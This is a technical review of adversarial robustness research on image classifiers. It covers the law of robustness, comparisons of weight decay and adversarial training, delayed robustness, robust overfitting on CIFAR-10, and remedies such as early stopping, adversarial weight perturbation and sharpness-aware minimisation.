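Counting distinguishable functions requires a limit on the weights, and Bubeck and Sellke assume that no weight is larger than some polynomial in $n$ and $d$. This limit enters the bound only through a logarithm. Multiplying the allowed size of the weights by 1,000 adds about 7 to the logarithm that multiplies $p$, so ordinary weight decay hardly changes the law. The limit is still necessary, because they constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.

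Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the law of robustness up to one logarithmic factor for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units, without restricting the weights. Each hidden unit creates a kink along a flat surface in input space. Kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel, so a network with a small Lipschitz constant can contain only mild kinks, however large its individual weights are. This limits the number of functions the proof has to count.

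Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they called highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion, far more than the 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of 2021. The theorem concerns training error and the L2 norm, whereas the experiments measured robust test accuracy under L∞ attacks.

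Later work has relaxed the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends it to inputs with heavier tails than Gaussian ones. The original bound still holds when $p$ is at most of the order of $n$, up to logarithms. For larger models and some of these distributions, the bound weakens to about $n\sqrt d/p$, so it no longer rules out a smooth fit with $n\sqrt d$ parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption. A bound of order $n^{1/d}$ then holds for any number of parameters, but this is a weak requirement in high dimensions. For 60,000 examples and an effective dimension of 15, $n^{1/d}$ is about 2.

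Large models are also not necessarily robust. Peter describes earlier work on random-feature models, which train only their last layer. By that work's measure of sensitivity, these models stay fragile however many parameters they have.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, the step from low robust error on training data to low robust error on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, approached this question through the gap between the two errors. If a model has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ and mean squared training error $r_0$, an attacker with an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$ can raise the training error to at most $(\sqrt{r_0}+\Lambda\varepsilon)^2$. On new data no model can have an error below $\sigma^2$, so the robust gap is at least

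$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{r_0}+\Lambda\varepsilon\big)^2$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $r_0=0.04$, $\Lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth model that has fitted noise therefore looks robust on its training data but performs worse on new data.

More and colleagues then derived a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant from this gap, without assuming isoperimetry. Across all smooth functions, the bound has the same order as before, $n^{1/d}$. For functions with a small average robust loss, which training aims for, the bound also depends on the perturbation budget. The result is a theorem without experiments, and it starts from a bound that is already weak in high dimensions, so it is not yet a practical guide to how large a robust network must be.

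## Adversarial training against weight decay in the 2014 and 2018 comparisons

Weight decay adds almost no computation to training, while adversarial training has to attack the network at every step, which takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training when the attack is seven-step PGD. If a penalty on the weights gave the same protection, there would be little reason to use adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that weight decay does not give the same protection, and a 2018 reply argued that weight decay is the sounder method.

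### The 2014 case against L1 weight decay

An L∞ attack adds very little to a linear classifier's loss on confident examples, whereas an L1 penalty keeps shrinking the weights even when every example has a good margin. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* therefore described L1 weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues added that if a model underfits, adversarial training only makes the underfitting worse.

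With more than two classes, an L1 penalty overestimates the attacker further, because it adds up the largest possible change in each class's score as if the attacker could perturb each score separately. Suppose three classes have the scores $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and $-x_1+x_2$, the first is correct, and the L∞ budget is 0.1. An attacker could move any one score by 0.2, so the penalty adds 0.6. But raising the second score by 0.2 lowers the third by 0.2. The best attack lowers both inputs by 0.1, which cuts the first class's lead over each other class by 0.2, so the loss rises by at most 0.2.

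The overestimate is even larger in a deep network, because an L1 penalty on a first layer with 240 units adds up the effects of 240 separate attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected that the L1 coefficient would have to be much smaller than the perturbation budget. On MNIST, adversarial training had worked with a budget of 0.25, but even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large, and training got stuck with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed normal training but did not improve generalisation.

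The hundredfold difference between 0.25 and 0.0025 means little, since the first limits a change to the input and the second multiplies a sum over a whole layer. The more important result is that no weight decay coefficient helped. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) objected in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that this evidence was limited. The 2014 paper gave one figure from one trial, did not describe the network's architecture, and did not test weight decay on logistic regression, the model its argument was about.

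### Shifting the data and scaling the loss

Galloway and colleagues start from the fact that rescaling a linear classifier leaves its decisions unchanged. Small weights are therefore not more robust in themselves. Their size matters because it sets the scale of the loss during training. Let $d$ be an example's distance from the boundary in the L2 norm, counted as negative if the classifier gets the example wrong. The margin is then $\|w\|_2\,d$, and the logistic loss is

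$$\log\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_2\,d}\big)$$

An attacker with an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$ changes it to

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\|w\|_2\,(d-\varepsilon)}\big)$$

Adversarial training thus shifts every example by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong side of the boundary. Weight decay leaves the examples where they are and reduces $\|w\|_2$, so the loss falls more gradually with distance from the boundary. The table compares the two effects on two correctly classified examples, one close to the boundary and one far away.

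| Weight norm | Shift $\varepsilon$ | Loss at distance 0.5 | Loss at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.474 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.974 | 0.0009 |

A shift of 0.4 and a fivefold reduction in the weights raise the loss of the nearer example by the same amount. The distant example contributes about a fifth of the total loss after the weights are reduced, but a negligible share after the shift. With very strong decay, all the examples count almost equally, and the weights point along the difference between the average images of the two classes.

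Too much weight decay makes the classifier underfit, and too large a perturbation budget in adversarial training moves all the data to the wrong side of the decision boundary. Galloway and colleagues found that adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 failed on MNIST. They prefer weight decay because it degrades gradually.

### Logistic regression on threes and sevens

They tested this idea on the 2014 paper's task, telling handwritten 3s from 7s with logistic regression. FGSM is the strongest possible L∞ attack on a linear model, so the error rates below are exact. In the 2014 paper, the model misclassified 1.6% of clean test images and 99% of images attacked with a budget of 0.25.

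Galloway and colleagues set the initial weights to the average 3 minus the average 7 and then trained with an L2 penalty of strength 0.05. The error under attack fell to 59%, and the clean error rose to 4%. With random initial weights and a penalty of 3.25, the clean error was also about 4%, and the error under attack was 64% with an L2 penalty and 43% with an L1 penalty. The error was lower with L1, as expected from the duality of L1 and L∞.

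An error of 59% is still worse than guessing between two classes. Galloway and colleagues reply that a perturbation of 0.25 along the average 3 or 7 makes some images ambiguous even to people.

Adversarial training did better than L2 weight decay on this attack. A model trained on FGSM examples with the same budget had about 4% error on clean examples, the same as the L2-penalised model. Its error under FGSM was 29%, about half the L2-penalised model's 59%.

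Galloway and colleagues nevertheless considered the adversarially trained model a poor one, because long training had left most of its weight on a few pixels. They built an attack that switched on the pixels with the largest positive or negative weights. Changing about 20 of the 784 pixels reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance or below. The undefended model resisted this attack but not FGSM, and the model with L2 decay was reasonably robust to both.

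The choice of norm explains this result. Suppose two classifiers both have weights with an L1 norm of 1, but one has ten weights of 0.1 and the other has 784 equal weights. An L∞ attacker can move both scores by the same amount, but an attacker who may change five pixels by 1 can move the first score by 0.5 and the second by only 0.006. Training against L∞ perturbations penalises the L1 norm of the weights, which favours concentrated weights like those of the first classifier. Galloway and colleagues got similarly concentrated weights from a strong L1 penalty. The weakness comes from defending against a single norm, and a weight penalty in the wrong norm has the same weakness.

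### Why the adversarial penalty may stay on

Galloway and colleagues did not see the adversarial penalty fade with a budget of 0.25, and they explain why by following training from the start.

A model with random weights classifies badly, so most attacked examples lie on the straight part of the loss curve, where adversarial training behaves like an L1 penalty of strength 0.25. The penalty fades only if predictions become more confident, but it shrinks the weights, which makes predictions less confident. By the time the examples reach the curved part of the loss, few weights are still above zero, and the remaining updates change them abruptly.

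A better boundary does not necessarily help either. If the budget exceeds an image's distance from a nearly perfect boundary, the attacked image looks like the other class, and training on it with the original label damages the boundary.

The two accounts agree on the formula but assume different budgets. The penalty fades only where the attack fails to change the model's answer, and in the model trained on FGSM examples 29% of test images ended up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. An attack with a budget of 0.25 is therefore too strong for the penalty to disappear. The 2014 argument holds for budgets that are small compared with the distance between the classes.

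In their reply, Galloway and colleagues also corrected the 2014 formula, in which the penalty had the wrong sign for one of the two classes. The corrected objective does not support their warning that a very large budget could teach a model to prefer wrong predictions. With all weights and the offset at zero, the loss is 0.693 on every example. An example that the model already gets wrong has a higher loss, and the attack raises it further. For a large enough budget, the best solution is to set all the weights to zero, as in linear regression.

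### A small network against a WideResNet on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues combined adversarial training with weight decay, using an L2 penalty of strength 0.001. Their network had four layers and 184,800 weights, about 0.4% as many as the 32-layer WideResNet that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. They trained it for 50 epochs on clean images, then for 200 epochs on seven-step PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

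With 26% of pixel values swapped at random, the small network's accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for the adversarially trained WideResNet and 15.4% for an ordinarily trained one. The adversarially trained WideResNet was ahead when fewer than about 11% of the values were swapped. Random swaps test noise tolerance, because they are not chosen to cause errors.

The small network was only slightly more robust than the WideResNet to a targeted attack that changes a few well-chosen values. On ten images, with at most 1% of the values changed, the attack succeeded in 20% of attempts against the small network and 33% against the WideResNet. On 100 images the rates were 26.9% and 28.4%.

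Under L∞ attacks with 20 PGD steps of 2/255, the WideResNet was more accurate at every budget up to about 40/255, five times the budget used in training. The small network was ahead only beyond that point, which is weak evidence for its robustness. Its accuracy had already fallen to about 15% near a budget of 16/255, so at 40/255 it was probably close to the 10% expected from guessing. The attack is also too short for budgets above 40/255, because 20 steps of 2/255 cannot move a pixel that starts near its original value to the edge of the allowed range.

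The comparison with the WideResNet cannot isolate the effect of weight decay, because the networks also differed in size and depth. The small one was also trained with label smoothing (slightly uncertain labels) and without data augmentation. Galloway and colleagues found that making a small network underfit in other ways, such as by changing the optimiser, made its accuracy fall more gradually under PGD and moved the crossing point to a smaller budget. Low capacity may therefore explain much of the small network's advantage at large budgets.

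The fair comparison is between two adversarially trained copies of the small network, one with the L2 penalty and one without. For budgets below 16/255, the penalty usually raised accuracy under PGD by 3 to 6 points, with a maximum gain of 6.8 points at 5/255. Above 16/255, the network without the penalty was slightly more accurate, though both were inaccurate. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports an effect of similar size on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a loss of 5.06 points of robust accuracy without L2 regularisation.

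The penalty also helped against random pixel swaps and gave smoother first-layer filters, some of which fell to zero. It did not lower the network's confidence on meaningless inputs. When Galloway and colleagues adjusted noise images to look like a chosen class, the network's confidence in classifying them was 41–81% with the penalty and 32–63% without it.

These tests predate AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies were probably lower than reported. It is less clear how a stronger attack would change the difference between the two copies. PGD with the usual loss can fail when a network's scores are very large, and weight decay keeps them small. If PGD failed in this way on the copy without decay, the results would understate the benefit of weight decay. On the present evidence, weight decay adds a few points of accuracy to adversarial training, but the CIFAR-10 experiments do not show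 that it can replace training on attacks.

### Weight decay on its own in deep networks

Scaling down the weights of a deep ReLU network without offsets does not change its decisions either. Halving the weights in each of four layers, for example, divides every class score by 16 and leaves their ranking the same. Weight decay can therefore make a deep network more robust only by changing which function training finds. Galloway and colleagues cite earlier work in which shallow convolutional networks with strong L2 decay came closer to the WideResNet's robustness than other published defences did. Most of those defences had worked by hiding gradients, so they are a weak comparison.

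Later research has looked for robustness that appears during long ordinary training. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, kept training networks well after they had fitted their data and saw accuracy under PGD rise late, with or without weight decay. They called this delayed robustness. In an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the rise began after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps robust accuracy almost matched clean accuracy.

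They linked the rise to a measure called local complexity, which estimates how many boundaries between regions of constant activation pattern lie near an input. To compute it, they took points a short distance forwards and backwards from the input along, say, 25 random perpendicular directions, and counted the hidden units that were on at some of these 50 points and off at others. During training the count typically fell, rose while the network was fitting its data, and fell again. Robustness appeared after this second fall began, as the region boundaries moved away from the data and towards the decision boundary. Batch normalisation removed or greatly delayed the effect, so the finding is less relevant to the many image classifiers that use batch normalisation.

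Humayun and colleagues report that raising the strength of weight decay from 0 to 1 on MNIST delayed robustness, but in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, weight decay could delay or hasten the second fall, depending on its strength.

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, found a more regular pattern with a related measure, the average density of region boundaries around the data. A larger decay coefficient $\lambda$ gave a lower density at the end of training, and the drop seemed to come earlier. Their theory bounds the density by a power of the weight norm. If the norm late in training has the size that earlier work predicts for smooth networks, the bound grows in proportion to $\log(1/\lambda)$, so cutting $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles it. Across their training runs, a linear fit to the bound explained about 70% of the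 variation in final density ($R^2 = 0.70$).

This figure applies to the link between weight decay and local complexity, and the link between local complexity and robustness is weaker. Patel and Montúfar prove that low complexity limits the average size of the network's input gradient, but the limit also depends on the Lipschitz constants of the network's later layers, which can grow during training. Their proof that a small average gradient rules out nearby adversarial examples covers only networks with a single input. In a separate MNIST experiment, robust accuracy rose as complexity fell. But with standard initial weights, the average gradient sometimes rose while complexity was falling, so the proposed explanation is incomplete.

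The robust accuracies that Humayun and colleagues measured with PGD are also open to doubt. Without weight decay, a classifier's scores can keep growing long after it fits its training data, which again can make PGD fail. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the test with AutoAttack, though with ten steps for each gradient attack instead of the standard 100. Robust accuracy still rose late in training. However, their budgets were only 0.03 on MNIST and 0.0025 on CIFAR-10, about a tenth and a twelfth of the standard values. The test supports delayed robustness against very small perturbations but does not confirm the results at larger budgets.

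Fahradyan and colleagues traced the effect to massive activations, a few values in the hidden layers that grow far larger than the rest. A unit with weights $w$ and offset $b$ switches on or off where $w^\top h+b=0$, and the distance of a hidden representation $h$ from that surface is $|w^\top h+b|/\|w\|_2$. With weights (1, 1, 1), no offset and $h=(0.5,-0.3,0)$, the distance is 0.12. If the third value grows to 100, the distance rises to about 58, so a small change in the input is unlikely to switch the unit.

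To test whether these values matter, they set the four largest to zero in a small vision transformer. The share of its predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, while setting four random values to zero lowered it only to 38.8%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 71.9% to 59.4%, so the large values do more than protect against attacks.

Fahradyan and colleagues did not vary the weight decay. They used none for most networks, citing the finding that decay postpones the effect, and 0.01 for the MNIST network. Late robustness therefore does not require weight decay, but we cannot tell from these experiments whether adding it would raise or lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The protection is small compared with adversarial training's. The vision transformer kept about 40% of its predictions on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.0025, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept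 45.8% accuracy under PGD at a budget more than twelve times as large.

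## Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training protects a network far better than weight decay does, but if it goes on too long, the network can get better at resisting attacks on its training images and worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this effect robust overfitting. Ordinary training of deep networks rarely does comparable harm, because test error usually keeps falling even after the network has memorised its training set. Adversarial training therefore needs regularisation, even though people often describe it as a regulariser.

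### What long training costs

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many more channels per layer than usual. They trained it for 200 passes through the data on ten-step PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and they cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 and 150 passes. Shortly after the first cut, the network misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images. By the end of training it misclassified 51.4%, although its error on attacked training images had kept falling. The same thing happened on other datasets:

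| Dataset and network | L∞ budget | Robust test error, best and final | Clean test error at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 18-layer ResNet | 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer ResNet | 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 50-layer ResNet | 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

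The networks and datasets differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful. On the first three datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published model. Its robust error had a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five passes, so the figure of 85.5% is approximate.

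Robust overfitting also appeared with L2 attacks, with one-step adversarial training and with TRADES. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the rise in error more gradual but did not prevent it, and their lowest error was higher than that of the schedule with sudden cuts. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 was mild at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets, up to 8/255.

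### Early stopping and the lead of TRADES

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the point in training where it was most robust. The choice of stopping point also changes how we should read earlier comparisons between methods. The reported robust error of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, about 9.6 points lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' network. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end of a full training schedule, its robust error rose to 50.6%. The published code had stopped training one pass through the data after the first cut in the learning rate, about when robust error is lowest.

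They then stopped ordinary PGD training early, using the same network design and 20-step attack as the TRADES evaluation. The resulting model had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly better than the reported TRADES result. Most of TRADES's apparent advantage had come from when training stopped.

These best figures are a little optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop training. To check how much this mattered, they trained an 18-layer residual network without 1,000 of the training images and used those images to choose the stopping point. The robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test set, so a small held-out set is enough for deciding when to stop.

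### Weight penalties and extra data as remedies

Rice and colleagues next tested whether standard regularisers could replace early stopping. They used the 18-layer network throughout and tuned each method separately. The methods included cutout, which hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last method added 500,000 unlabelled images, using labels predicted by an ordinary classifier.

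| Remedy | Final robust error | Best robust error | Difference | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% | 0.2 | 18.2% |
| L1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% | 4.4 | 15.9% |
| L2 penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% | 8.8 | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% | 2.1 | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% | 2.8 | 23.3% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1% | 40.2% | 6.9 | 23.0% |

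In the L2 row, the preprint and the published version both give the difference as 55.2, but subtraction gives 8.8. Both also give two values for the best L2 coefficient, 0.005 in a figure caption and 0.05 in the text. An appendix to the preprint gives a different final error, 51.4%, but the same difference of 8.8. Whichever final error is right, the L2 penalty did worse than early stopping.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same network design without any remedy in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) and ended with a robust error of about 57%. By that measure, a tuned L2 penalty hardly prevents robust overfitting.

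Rice and colleagues tried four L1 penalty coefficients from 0.000005 to 0.005 and six L2 coefficients from 0.0005 to 5. Weak penalties left robust overfitting in place, and strong ones removed it only by making the network so simple that training and test error were equally high. No setting in between removed the overfitting and kept the error low. Cutout and mixup had the same problem to a lesser degree.

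Combining a penalty with early stopping gives roughly the figures in the "best" column, where the L2 penalty does 0.3 points better than early stopping alone, mixup does 0.4 points better, and the L1 penalty does 1.9 points worse. Early stopping gives a clean error about 2.5 points higher than training to the end with the L2 penalty. The next case covers how much weight decay to use in adversarial training.

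Extra data was the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping, with a best robust error of 40.2%. The 6.9-point difference in that row comes mainly from noise. Even after training had converged, robust test error varied by almost ten points from pass to pass, without a steady upward trend, so picking a good checkpoint is still necessary. Researchers now also train on large sets of synthetic images from generative models. If these images resemble the test images too closely, they may inflate robustness scores, a question that Pan and three colleagues raised about RobustBench in 2025.

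Larger networks are also more robust, although they still overfit. Rice and colleagues found that doubling the width factor of a Wide ResNet from 10 to 20 lowered its robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best point in training and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end. The wider network should have done worse if excess capacity alone caused overfitting. Longer training and greater width both let a network fit its training data more closely, but only longer training made it less robust on new images.

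### Flat minima and adversarial weight perturbation

Another line of work studies the shape of the training loss around the final weights. Suppose two networks have the same training loss, and moving one weight by a distance $t$ raises the loss by $50t^2$ in the first and by $0.5t^2$ in the second. The sharpness, meaning the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the weights, is 100 in the first and 1 in the second. New data shift the loss surface slightly. If this shift is equivalent to moving the weight by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 in the first network and by 0.005 in the second. The flatter network's loss should therefore rise less on new data.

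Earlier attempts to link flat loss surfaces to smaller gaps between training and test robustness in adversarial training had failed. Wu and colleagues argued that those attempts changed the weights but kept the adversarial examples made for the original network, which are too weak against the altered network and make its loss look lower than it is. They instead generated new examples for every set of weights. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the loss surface stayed flat until the network was most robust, at epoch 103, and then grew sharper as the gap widened. TRADES, early stopping and training with extra data all gave flatter surfaces and smaller gaps than plain adversarial training.

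A flat surface doesn't guarantee robustness, though. The network that stopped training early had the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but it was not the most robust on test images. It resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images, about 20 percentage points fewer than after full training. Flatness limits how much robustness a network loses between training and test images, so the network must also be robust on its training images.

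Wu and colleagues therefore tried to flatten the surface while training continued. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, puts a second attacker into the objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here $\theta_l$ is the weights of layer $l$, $v_l$ is the change to them, and $\gamma$ is a small fraction. The limit is relative because a fixed limit, like an L2 penalty, would treat differently scaled copies of the same ReLU network differently. Each training step goes as follows:

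1. PGD finds a damaging perturbation for each image in the batch.
2. With those images fixed, one gradient step changes the weights in the direction that raises the batch's average loss the most, up to the limit for each layer.
3. The algorithm computes the ordinary weight update at the perturbed weights, applies it, and then removes the perturbation $v$.

Input perturbations are computed separately for each image, but a single weight perturbation must increase the loss over the whole batch. One weight step per batch was enough, so the extra computation is small.

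Wu and colleagues report that the method notably improved the robustness of several kinds of adversarial training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that most of this improvement comes from suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations also raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones reduced it, probably because the network had to use capacity to resist changes to its weights.

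*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to compressed networks by perturbing the importance scores used to choose which weights to remove from a robust network. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of a pruned 18-layer network under AutoAttack by about 0.5 to 1.3 points.

Averaging the weights during training is another way to look for flat regions, without a second attacker. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, lists benchmark results for multi-step adversarial training with and without weight averaging. With averaging, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.33% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.44% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100. The benchmark selects each network's checkpoint on held-out images, so early stopping alone probably can't explain the gain.

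### Sharpness-aware minimisation without adversarial examples

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, perturbs the weights in the same way but trains on unaltered images. Its inventors designed it to improve clean accuracy. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that it also makes networks more robust. A longer study by the same researchers and others, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested networks with AutoAttack under an L2 budget of 32/255:

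| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the Adam optimiser | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM raised both clean and robust accuracy, which adversarial training seldom does, but it gave less than half the robustness of adversarial training. The attack budget was 32/255, a quarter of the 128/255 that Rice and colleagues used for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. SAM would presumably protect much less at the larger budget.

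Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the effect to a duality between inputs and weights. In a layer that computes $z=Wx$, an attacker who changes the input by $\delta$ produces $Wx+W\delta$, and one who changes the weights by $\Delta$ produces $Wx+\Delta x$. Both attacks perturb the $z$ passed to the next layer, so training against one should help against the other.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. To first order, a weight change of Frobenius norm at most $\rho$ can raise the loss by up to $\rho\,\|x\|_2\|g\|_2$, and an input change of L2 norm at most $\varepsilon$ can raise it by up to $\varepsilon\,\|W^\top g\|_2$. Both increases shrink if training makes $g$ smaller, but the second also depends on $W$ and can be as large as $\varepsilon\,\sigma(W)\|g\|_2$, where $\sigma(W)$ is the largest singular value of $W$. Perturbing the weights puts no direct limit on $\sigma(W)$,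 so a network can tolerate changes to its weights and still amplify changes to its input. This may be why SAM gives only part of the protection.

Zhang, He and colleagues also proved a result for the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones that an attacker can reverse. They measured the weight on the reliable feature divided by the total weight on the $n$ weak ones. If the reliable feature agrees with the label with probability $p$ and each weak one has mean $\eta y$, the best ratio in ordinary training is

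$$W_R=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}$$

Adversarial training with a budget $\varepsilon<\eta$ replaces $\eta$ by $\eta-\varepsilon$ in the ratio, and SAM with a small perturbation $\varepsilon$ multiplies the ratio by about $1+\tfrac23\varepsilon^2$. With the earlier values, $p=0.95$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, ordinary training gives a ratio of 0.0049. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 triples this to 0.0147. SAM with a perturbation of 0.1 increases it by 0.7%, about as much as adversarial training with a budget of 0.0002. The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but in this model SAM is a very weak substitute for adversarial training. The model is linear, and Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not carry over directly to deep networks.

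### Three explanations and their tests

Researchers don't agree on why robust overfitting happens. One explanation is that the network runs out of images it can learn robustly and starts to memorise the rest. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each of several designs on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds. They stopped training each network at its most robust point and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong. There would be hardly any such images if the mistakes were mostly chance. They found 5,217 with an 18-layer residual network, about a tenth of the training set, 8,979 with the small MobileNet-V2, and 1,697 with a Wide ResNet like the one Rice and colleagues used. Because larger networks can learn many of these images, bad labels cannot account for most of them.

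One theory models robust overfitting in a two-layer network. Each image has one informative patch and several patches of random noise. In most images the informative patch contains a feature that the network can represent, but in a few it contains one that the network cannot. The network can lower its loss on those few images only by memorising their noise, and the weights that do this eventually outweigh the useful feature on new images. The theory needs only a handful of such images, which would explain why even a large network, which has relatively few of them, still overfits. The theory assumes that the attacker can change only the informative patch.

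Lee and Chung tested the explanation through distillation, in which a network learns from the predicted probabilities of another network, the teacher, instead of the correct labels. Suppose a network trained with logistic loss outputs $z$ on an unlearnable image. With a fixed label, the loss has a slope of −½ at $z=0$, so training keeps pushing the output up. If the teacher gives both classes a probability of 50%, the loss is $\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-z})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{z})$, whose slope at $z=0$ is zero, so training doesn't push the network to memorise the noise. An uncertain teacher should therefore prevent robust overfitting, but even a very robust teacher should fail to prevent it if its predictions are confident.

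The experimental results were consistent with this. Using a network's own most robust checkpoint as the teacher suppressed overfitting, while using its final checkpoint made it worse. Some very robust outside teachers also made it worse. The teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images predicted the student's robustness well.

Wei, Guo and Wang propose instead that the network loses features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". If a wheel feature gives both "car" and "truck" a score of 5 and the other eight classes a score of 0, the loss on a car is 0.72, and extra weight on the feature cannot bring it below $\ln 2$, about 0.69. A feature found only in cars would give a loss of 0.06 with the same score. Early in training, when the loss is high, both kinds of feature reduce it. Later, the only way to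 reduce it further is to drop the shared features, although they would still help on new images.

To test this, they multiplied each feature in the last hidden layer by its weight for the correct class, averaged these products over the attacked test images of that class, and compared the averages between classes. The more similar two classes' averages are, the more features the classes share. In an 18-layer network, the similarity rose until the network was most robust, at epoch 108, and had fallen sharply by the end of training. It fell further at larger attack budgets, where robust overfitting is worse. With distillation, which reduced overfitting, the similarity barely changed.

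This evidence is correlational, and a network that memorises particular images would also rely less on shared features. Wei, Guo and Wang accept that memorisation contributes to the fall in robustness. The distillation result doesn't separate the two explanations either, because soft labels would both preserve shared features and discourage memorisation. Confident, robust teachers can make students worse, which favours the memorisation account, since such teachers should have learned the shared features well.

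The third explanation is that late training moves the weights into a sharp region of the loss surface. The evidence includes an intervention as well as a correlation, since adversarial weight perturbation directly flattens the surface and reduces robust overfitting. But sharpness could still be a side effect of memorisation, in which case preventing memorisation would also flatten the surface. The three explanations are probably compatible, and memorisation is the most likely starting point.

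Learning theory suggests that the adversarial loss itself may contribute to robust overfitting. As a function of the weights, this loss has kinks, because the worst perturbation can change suddenly. In a linear model with one weight, the attack reduces the margin by $\varepsilon|w|$, and the slope of this term jumps from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ at $w=0$. *PRBench* (2025) describes work by Xiao and colleagues that accounts for such jumps with an extra term $\eta$ and derives an upper bound on the generalisation gap that grows in proportion to $\eta$. In the one-weight model, $\eta$ is the size of the jump, $2\varepsilon$, which fits the observation that larger perturbation budgets cause more robust overfitting. However, a large upper bound does not prove a large gap. More and colleagues list other explanations, including one that attributes the difficulty to how complex a function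 a network must be able to express to be robust on new data.

### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

One-step adversarial training, which uses FGSM in place of PGD, takes much less computation but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses to almost zero partway through training while accuracy under FGSM stays high. The network has adapted to a weak attack, so a stronger attack on the training images reveals the problem immediately. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is a fall in robustness to the same attack on new images, so no measurement on the training images reveals it.

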